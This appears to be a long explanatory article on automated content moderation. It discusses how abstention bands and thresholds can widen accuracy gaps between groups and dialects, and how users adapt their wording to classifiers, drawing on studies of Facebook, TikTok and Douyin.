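*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) first showed this pattern across several kinds of data. The study used five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text in which a model can do well on average by relying on a misleading clue. In CelebA, for example, the task was to identify a person's hair colour and the clue was gender. In a set of online comments, the task was to detect toxicity and the clue was whether the comment mentioned Christianity. Each group combined a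 correct label with the presence or absence of the clue, or with its value, such as toxic comments that mention Christianity. These groups are not communities of users, so the results show what can happen to a community only if a classifier relies on a similar shortcut for that community's posts.

As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing:

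- On CelebA, its accuracy started below 50% and fell further.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as the model went from deciding everything to deciding half. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
- On the online comments, its accuracy rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others.

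Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of each decision, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. A low-confidence decision has a margin near zero, and a confident mistake has a large negative one. Abstaining removes the decisions near zero, both right and wrong, but leaves the confident mistakes, because confidence alone doesn't distinguish them from confident correct decisions. If a harmless post in B's dialect scores 0.97, software blocks it, and a person will see it only if the author appeals.

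The band's effect on a group depends on how the group's margins are distributed. In the invented example below, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Share still decided | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
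| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the last row, more of the curve lies below −1 than above 1, so abstaining on scores between −1 and 1 leaves mostly mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy on the remaining cases if its accuracy started at 50% or higher, and lowers it otherwise.

### Comparison with group-blind abstention

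A group that starts with more errors might do worse under any system, so Jones and colleagues built a group-blind reference for a fair comparison. It has as many right and wrong automatic decisions as the real classifier, but they are drawn at random from all the classifier's right and wrong decisions, regardless of group. In the opening example, the classifier still makes 1,456 of its 1,750 correct decisions and 144 of its 250 wrong ones automatically. Applying those proportions to each group would give A an accuracy of 96% and B an accuracy of 85%, a gap of 11 points instead of 16. In the experiments, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups.

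Matching the reference is hard when the groups' error rates start far apart. With a very narrow band, the classifier must abstain proportionally more often on the group with more errors. If the error rate is 5% for group A and 20% for group B, the classifier must abstain on B's posts at least four times as often as on A's. An operator who wants the band to help B's accuracy as much as A's may therefore have to review even more of B's posts.

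Later work confirmed the effect but found exceptions. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images with text. On Waterbirds, which combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-blind reference in five of six tests. In one test, it was 28.1%, against 22.7% for the reference. On NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six settings, no test showed a clear excess. The models tested on Waterbirds were more confident when the bird matched its background, and the background is the kind of misleading clue that Jones and colleagues had studied.

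Sahoo and colleagues also measured how often the models decided images from each group, which the 2020 paper left to future work. When they set the threshold so that the models would decide about 80% of the Waterbirds images, the share decided in the least-covered group was 13 to 22 points below the average. A different confidence measure cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, the same measure raised the worst group's error rate by more than 5 points.

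They argue that any such fix should do better than random noise. Mixing random numbers into the scores also evens out coverage, because purely random selection gives every group the same chance of review, but it makes the band worse at catching mistakes. With one of the three models, the alternative measure did no better than noise on NICO++.

Some gaps between groups are small. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts students' answers and abstains on about 20% of them. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and those who gave no gender. It varied more with age, from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones.

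### Dialect and the labels behind the scores

The best-known group difference in moderation concerns African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. In 2019 two teams showed that toxicity classifiers were more likely to flag text in this dialect as toxic.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by paid annotators. Among tweets the annotators considered inoffensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both results are possible only if the annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive. With that many labelled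 offensive, the classifier could be right most of the time by flagging nearly everything. An operator who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured African American English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on millions of tweets by users whose language was black-aligned or white-aligned. One classifier classified 17% of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. In most cases the difference shrank but did not disappear when they compared only tweets containing the same keyword. The tweets had no human labels, so some of the difference could reflect differences in what people wrote.

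The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes", compared with 33.1% among annotators who had been told about the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators with more racist beliefs are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels can still be perfectly calibrated against them for both groups. The middle band would not catch the bias either, because a mistake repeated consistently in the training data does not make the classifier less confident.

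### Tests of newer filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, so each request had six versions with the same content. The table shows how an open-source filter treated harmless prompts and how OpenAI's moderation service treated harmful ones.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by the open filter | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
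|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

The open filter wrongly flagged far more harmless prompts in two dialects but fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged harmless prompts in any version, but it missed somewhat more harmful ones in dialect. Its detection rate also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian. So bias against dialect can mean too much blocking or too little protection, depending on the filter.

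Kim and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling alone could explain the results. They added typing errors to the standard prompts until a language-and-image model scored them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The open filter flagged about as many harmless prompts as it had without the errors, so it was apparently reacting to the dialects themselves. But a machine produced the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them, so the rates for real users may differ.

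The assistants themselves have a similar problem in Arabic. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. A model's safety in standard Arabic did not predict whether it would be more or less safe in the regional varieties.

The group's name seems to matter more than dialect when posts are about a group rather than by its members. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024. On one test set, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. The team also sampled wrongful flags from all five services and attributed only 1% to 7% of them to dialect. Neutral or descriptive statements that mentioned a group accounted for 53% of Google's wrongful flags and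 27% of OpenAI's. These shares depend on the test sets, which may contain less dialect than a real platform.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed are harder still, because the same word can be friendly from a member and abusive from an outsider. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the judgements of eight language models and moderation systems with those of community members on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement was close to chance overall, and worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard, a safety filter built mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of the systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

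More capable models will not solve the whole problem, however. The annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, which often cannot be determined from the text alone. This is request ambiguity, which calls for context. Chance and Chang instead tried adding to one system's rule that reclaimed language is not a violation. The system's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. It made fewer mistakes mainly because it had become more lenient, and it would probably miss more real abuse.

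### Wrong decisions and unequal reviews

A higher score can harm a user by causing a wrong automatic decision or an unnecessary review. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard English on average. With the example thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, a rise from 0.02 to 0.036 does not change the decision, but a rise from 0.15 to 0.27 sends the post to a reviewer, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 turns a review into an automatic block.

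Two of the image prompts show the difference. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. A request for a boy on a skateboard went from 0.05 to 0.92. With the same thresholds, the dialect version of the bed request would have to wait for a reviewer, while the dialect version of the skateboard request would be refused automatically. Widening the band to 0.95 would give the skateboard request a chance of correction, but it would also send more dialect prompts to reviewers.

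Whether a review is a burden depends on what would happen without one. If a single threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the request for the bed, the review gives the requester a chance to get the picture. If the system would otherwise have allowed the request, the review only adds delay and scrutiny. In the opening example, the software would have decided correctly on 226 of B's 300 referred posts and 68 of A's 100. If a platform demotes posts until someone reviews them, B's authors also lose more of their audience, and they lose it for longer if few reviewers know the dialect.

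Reviewers may also treat the groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses judges who get a computer's advice on sentencing only when the model is confident. If the model is less certain about women or people from racialised communities, judges will sentence them without its advice more often. Whether this helps or harms them depends on how well judges decide alone. In moderation, a reviewer who knows African American English could correct many of the classifier's mistakes, while one who finds the dialect offensive would confirm them. Telling reviewers about the dialect could help, since it made the annotators more lenient, although rating tweets for a study is not the same as moderating under time pressure.

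### Equal accuracy before abstention

If accuracy gaps cause much of the later disparity, closing them before adding a band should help. Jones and colleagues tried group DRO, a training method that minimises error on the group where the model does worst, instead of average error. The groups then had similar accuracy and margin distributions, and abstention helped the worst group about as much as the group-blind reference would, apart from small gaps on two datasets. The method needs training examples labelled by group, which a platform may not have.

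Kim and colleagues got most of the same benefit with a simpler method. They trained a filter on data in which only 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, and its accuracy on the worst group averaged 84.6%. When they drew each training batch evenly from all groups, that accuracy rose to 90.8%, and group DRO added less than a point. Results varied widely between training runs. When dialect prompts made up at least 1% of the data, the gap almost vanished even with ordinary training. Collecting a few hundred more dialect examples might therefore help more than using a sophisticated training method, at least for prompts as uniform as these machine-written ones.

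Neither approach corrects biased labels. If annotators wrongly marked half the harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, a model that repeated their mistakes could still score as equally accurate across groups. For equal accuracy to mean much, the platform needs new labels from people who understand the dialect.

### Thresholds for each group

An operator can also equalise the share of each group's posts that it reviews. In the opening example, this would mean 200 reviews for A and 200 for B, instead of 100 and 300. The classifier would then decide another 100 of B's posts, including some it is likely to get wrong, while reviewers spend time on 100 easier posts from A. A shared threshold will rarely give equal coverage at every setting, since Sahoo and colleagues prove that it does so only if the scores carry no information about the group.

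*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) gives a method for adjusting any classifier to meet chosen limits on disparity and abstention. The method needs many posts from the groups, but nobody has to label whether those posts break the rules, so a platform could use ordinary traffic. In the paper's tests, a moderate rate of abstention avoided the loss of accuracy that usually comes with making decisions fairer.

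The platform still has to know who belongs to which group. Few sites ask for users' race or dialect, and software that guesses from the text will make mistakes. The 2019 researchers kept only users whose language was estimated to be at least 80% that of one group. That is acceptable for measuring an average difference, but a live system must also assign a threshold to the users this cutoff leaves out. People might reasonably object to a company estimating their race to decide how strictly to judge their posts.

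### Guarantees for each group

An operator can instead promise the same maximum error rate to every group, rather than only to users as a whole, as in the second view. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on exam questions grouped by features such as difficulty. With one threshold for all questions, the models exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With a separate guarantee for each group, two of the three models stayed within the limit in every trial on one exam, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder exam, one model answered no questions.

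Error rates are hard to guarantee for small groups because each guarantee requires many examples. Salem and colleagues required at least 30 calibration examples per group. If a classifier decides 30 posts without an error, the operator can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes 149 error-free decisions. Showing this for five groups at once, with the same overall confidence, takes 228 per group.

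Guaranteeing an error limit for each group mostly replaces wrong decisions with reviews. If the classifier is much less accurate for group B, it can meet the limit only by abstaining on more of B's posts. A regulator who checked only error rates would find the groups equal, even though more of B's posts were waiting for review. When most of a group's errors are high-confidence, as on CelebA, there may be no threshold that meets the limit.

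### When fair means different things

Equal error rates can also conflict with other forms of equality, such as blocks being equally likely to be correct for each group. Suppose 10% of A's posts and 20% of B's break a rule, and the classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless posts in both groups. Out of 1,000 posts from each group, it blocks 135 of A's and 220 of B's. Of the blocked posts, 33% of A's and 18% of B's are harmless, so a block is nearly twice as likely to be a mistake if the post came from A.

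*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) calls the property that fails here sufficiency, which requires that blocked posts be equally likely to be violations in every group, and that the same hold for allowed posts. Abstention could restore it if the operator sent A's least certain blocks to reviewers until 82% of the rest were violations, though A would then have more posts under review. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a classifier that must decide every case cannot always equalize error rates either, so a middle band gives an operator options that a single threshold does not. It also warns that abstaining when confidence is low affects small subgroups most. A platform might review men's and women's posts at equal rates, and do the same across dialects, yet still send most posts by women who write in one dialect to review.

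## Do users adapt to the thresholds?

If Facebook published its scores, the retired teacher could see that the post about slapping a minister would score 0.92, just above a removal threshold of 0.9. The teacher could then drop the post, tone it down to "That minister is a disgrace", or keep the call for a slap but disguise the wording. All three choices avoid removal, but disguising the wording also makes the classifier's scores less reliable.

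In the invented example from the first section, 95 of the 100 posts scored 0.95 break the rule, as do 180 of the 300 posts scored 0.60. If users disguise the wording of 50 of those 95 violations and the posts now score 0.60, the share of violations rises from 60% to 66% among posts scored 0.60 and falls from 95% to 90% among posts still scored 0.95. Reviewers also get 950 posts instead of 900. If the disguised posts scored 0.01, nobody would review them. The loss of accuracy can be large. The prompt classifier discussed under the second view did much worse on prompts reworded to evade safeguards.

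### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) gives the example of loan applicants who adjust their applications, at some cost, to fit a bank's approval rule. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) traces the concern to work by Dalvi and colleagues more than a decade earlier. Researchers usually credit Hardt and colleagues (2016) with the standard model.

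In that model, people change what the classifier sees if the benefit outweighs the effort and lost clarity. Suppose publication is worth 3 units to an author, and each 0.1 reduction in the score requires 1 unit of effort or lost clarity. Authors will then reword any post that scores up to 0.3 above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, only posts that originally scored above 0.9 remain blocked. An operator who foresees this can lower the threshold to 0.3, so that posts originally scored above 0.6 are no longer worth rewording. But people must then also reword posts that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.6, many of which are harmless.

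That burden can fall unevenly, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Some people find it harder than others to change their wording, and writers whose dialect raises their scores must change more to get below a threshold.

The standard model treats every change as gaming, where the post gets a different score but still breaks the rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies cases where the same action changes both the score and the outcome it is meant to predict. If the teacher disguises the word "slap", the post still calls for violence, but if the teacher writes "That minister is a disgrace" instead, it no longer does, and the lower score is correct. A platform may welcome that change, but if the original post was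 allowed, the teacher has given up saying something the rule permits.

### Who uses substitute words

"Algospeak" is the usual name for words people substitute to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalived" for "killed". It can also involve sound and images, which *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) examines on TikTok.

Many people who alter their words to avoid moderation believe that their posts are allowed. Yates (2024) interviewed the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship" and describes it as a response to software that may wrongly classify content as inappropriate. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, cites interviews in which TikTok creators similarly said they wanted to reach their audience despite moderation they considered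 inconsistent and biased.

Zhao also measured the practice in 200,913 Chinese videos that summarise films, from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao compared captions with a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms, counting only cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. About 80% of channels altered words at least once, but only 15% of videos contained an altered word. Words about killing had the highest rate of alteration, at about 6%. The true rates are higher because the count left out other kinds of substitution.

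To estimate how many of these changes were necessary, Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky language. Neither tool flagged 110 of the 171 altered words. Most of the words that the tools did flag were ones creators had left unchanged. The tools are not Douyin's classifier, so this doesn't prove that Douyin would have allowed the 110 words. But a Douyin vice president has said that the platform restricts many such terms only in online selling, and that the need to avoid the word "money" is a rumour.

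### Beliefs and experience

In *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. After weighting, 12.8% said that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed that it had limited a post's reach. Disabled respondents reported both more often, even among people who had posted on controversial topics. But beliefs about moderation did not closely follow experience. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think that TikTok's software censored posts about social justice, although none of them reported having such a post removed.

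People can learn these beliefs from other users, and the resulting behaviour can seem to confirm them. The BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that people posting about August 2025 protests in Los Angeles called them a "music festival" to get past the algorithms. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, so the coded videos attracted more engagement than ordinary ones, which convinced people that the censorship was real.

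After American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, some users similarly claimed that the app was suppressing political topics, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, political scientists report that posts mentioning "ice", "trump" and "epstein" fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts mentioning "recipe" and "oscar", which fits TikTok's explanation of a server outage. The researchers could not rule out suppression on a small scale or in private messages.

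But users have some grounds for suspicion. The BBC notes that Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by poor, disabled or LGBTQ+ people. TikTok said it had already ended the practice.

### Self-protection and evasion by rule-breakers

Some people use coded language to spread content that platforms have good reason to remove. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in communities that promote eating disorders: platforms ban terms, and members adopt new ones and convey meaning through images and sound, which text filters cannot detect. But people who break the rules do not always need to hide what they mean. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed far-right videos on TikTok and found that few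 disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit.

The form of a coded word does not show why somebody used it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies ways of encoding meaning, points out that vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves. It argues that detecting such language should support judgement in context, with human review where appropriate.

Treating a substitute word as proof of a violation can block many harmless posts. Suppose that, among the 10,000 invented posts, a fifth of the 545 violations and a twentieth of the harmless posts contain substitute words. That gives about 109 violations and 473 harmless posts, so a rule that blocked them all would be wrong 81% of the time. A substitute word is still useful evidence, because 19% of the posts that contain one are violations, compared with about 5% of all posts. That could justify sending a post to a reviewer,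 but not blocking it automatically.

### Facebook's hide and delete thresholds

The best evidence on how real thresholds affect behaviour comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022). The researchers, one of whom (Cheng) worked at Meta, studied 412 million public comments in English by adult American Facebook users between June and August 2022, and focused on the classifier for violence and incitement.

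Facebook hid a comment if its score passed one threshold and deleted it if the score passed a second, higher one. Readers could see a hidden comment only if they changed a setting to show all comments. When Facebook deleted a comment, it also warned the author and, if the author had another recent violation, suspended them from posting for a day.

The researchers compared comments scored within 0.05 of each threshold, above and below, and gave more weight to the closest. Comments just above the deletion threshold are much like those just below it, but Facebook is more likely to delete them, so the comparison resembles an experiment that deletes comments at random. Simply comparing people who write violent comments with people who don't would show little about the effect of moderation, because those groups already differ.

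Some comments below the threshold were also deleted, for example after user reports, and some above it stayed up. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. If crossing the threshold raised that chance by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer later violations per user.

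They measured rule-breaking by counting how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. The table gives the main results. "First-time offenders" are users without a recent violation. The figures for this group cover the following seven days and include posts as well as comments.

| Outcome | Average just below the deletion threshold | Effect of deletion | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | +0.7 |
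| Later violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | +0.02 |
| Later comments by first-time offenders | 13 | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| Later violations by first-time offenders | 0.23 | −0.12 | +0.01 |

All the effects of deletion in the table are statistically significant, and none of the effects of hiding are. "Short" threads had 20 or fewer comments before the comment in question. Violations in these threads also fell among people other than the comment's author. In longer threads, deletion had no significant effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with three fewer violations or seven more.

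Part of the fall in violations came from people commenting less, but deletion also seems to have changed how they commented. In short threads, comments fell by about 48% and violations by about 63%, so the share of comments that broke the rules fell by roughly 30%. Over 28 days, first-time offenders went back to commenting at about their usual rate but still had 0.19 fewer violations, and repeat offenders had 0.28 fewer.

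Some of that change may have been evasion. If an author learned to make the same threats in words that Facebook's systems missed, this would appear in the study as a fall in rule-breaking. To distinguish evasion from compliance, people would have to read a sample of the later comments, including those that Facebook left alone.

### No bunching below the thresholds

If users knew their scores and edited comments until they passed, comments would bunch just below a threshold. The researchers checked for this with the McCrary test, which detects a jump in the number of items at a cut-off, and found no sign of one. They also repeated the whole analysis on users' behaviour before the comment, when the threshold could not yet have affected it, and found no significant differences.

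The absence of bunching supports the comparison, but it is little evidence of what would happen if Facebook published its thresholds. Users did not see their scores, so they could not aim just below the limit. They could still have adapted in ways the test does not detect. A person who stops posting threats leaves no comment to count, and one who rewords a threat without seeing its score might lower the score by 0.1 or by 0.6, so reworded comments need not cluster just below the limit.

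### Does demotion discourage borderline posts?

The results on hiding don't support Zuckerberg's argument for demotion, that people will post less provocative content if fewer people see it. The study was large enough to detect a useful effect. For first-time offenders, the 95% confidence interval over seven days rules out a reduction of more than about 0.01 violations per user, which is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion.

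Deletion was more severe than hiding, but Facebook also warned users when it deleted their comments, whereas users may never have noticed that a comment was hidden. The warning could explain much of the difference in effect, and a demotion that came with a notice might work better. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already, so the study measured the effect of deletion relative to hiding. The effect relative to leaving a comment fully visible might be larger.

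The design also cannot detect a change that affects everyone. If all users gradually learned that angry comments get few replies and became slightly milder, those just above the hiding threshold would still behave like those just below it, and the estimated effect would be zero. Zuckerberg's claim is partly about this kind of general incentive, and it concerns posts competing for an audience more than comments in a thread. A platform could test it by introducing demotion in some regions before others and comparing how provocative new posts became.

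### Keeping thresholds secret

Keeping thresholds secret makes it hard to write a post that scores just below the limit, but people can still learn from what happens to their own and other people's posts. Secrecy also leaves them guessing which words are safe. Zhao argues that these guesses influence algospeak more than platforms' actual moderation does. YouTube, Meta and TikTok told the BBC that they have no lists of banned words, but this does not persuade users who see posts disappear without a clear explanation.

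A platform can keep its scores secret and still publish its rules in detail. The teacher needs to know whether Facebook allows jokes about slapping ministers, and can follow that rule without knowing that the threshold is 0.9.

### Random review

If reviewers also check random posts from outside the middle band, a low score no longer guarantees that nobody will read a post. If each post has a 1% chance of review, there is a 63% chance that a reviewer will see at least one of 100 disguised threats from the same person. But the platform in the third view, with 10 million posts a day and time for 20,000 reviews, could not check 1% of its posts. If it used a tenth of its reviews on random posts, that 63% chance would fall to 2%.

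Random review is more useful for measurement. If violations rose from 1% to 2% of the posts that software allows, a daily sample of 2,000 such posts would contain about 40 violations instead of 20. The operator would know its scores had become less reliable, even if nobody had reported the posts.

### Frequent retraining

New training data can teach a classifier the latest substitute words, but users can then switch to others. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) helps explain why some improvements last longer. A spurious feature, one that merely tends to accompany the outcome, no longer predicts it reliably once people adapt. For example, the word "murder" may be common in threats, but people can make threats without it. A call to hurt somebody is part of what makes a post a threat, so a classifier that recognises such calls in any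 wording should be harder to evade.

An operator can also try to anticipate how users will respond. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* does this by including a model of people's reactions in training. Reactions are easier to model for a loan application with a fixed set of questions than for language, where people keep inventing expressions. The paper noted in 2021 that such methods were not widely used.

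Retraining can also harm people who use coded words to protect themselves. If reviewers label most posts with a new substitute as violations, the next classifier will give higher scores to harmless posts that contain it. The people who wrote those posts may conclude that they need another substitute.

### Giving clear reasons

Explanations can reduce rule-breaking as well as unnecessary caution. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study of Reddit in which users who received explanations for removals broke fewer rules afterwards. Creators also seem to pay attention to specific warnings. In Zhao's data, videos with built-in advertisements had fewer altered words overall than other videos, but more altered superlatives such as "best". Chinese advertising law restricts superlatives, and Douyin tells sellers to avoid them. This evidence is weak because only 498 videos had built-in advertisements.

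The comedian Alex Pearlman told the BBC that TikTok had removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day, without showing which part broke a rule. His appeals failed, and he began to call Epstein "the Island Man", although he knew many viewers would not understand. If TikTok had quoted the offending sentence and named the rule, he could have learned whether the name was the problem, without learning the score at which TikTok removes a video.
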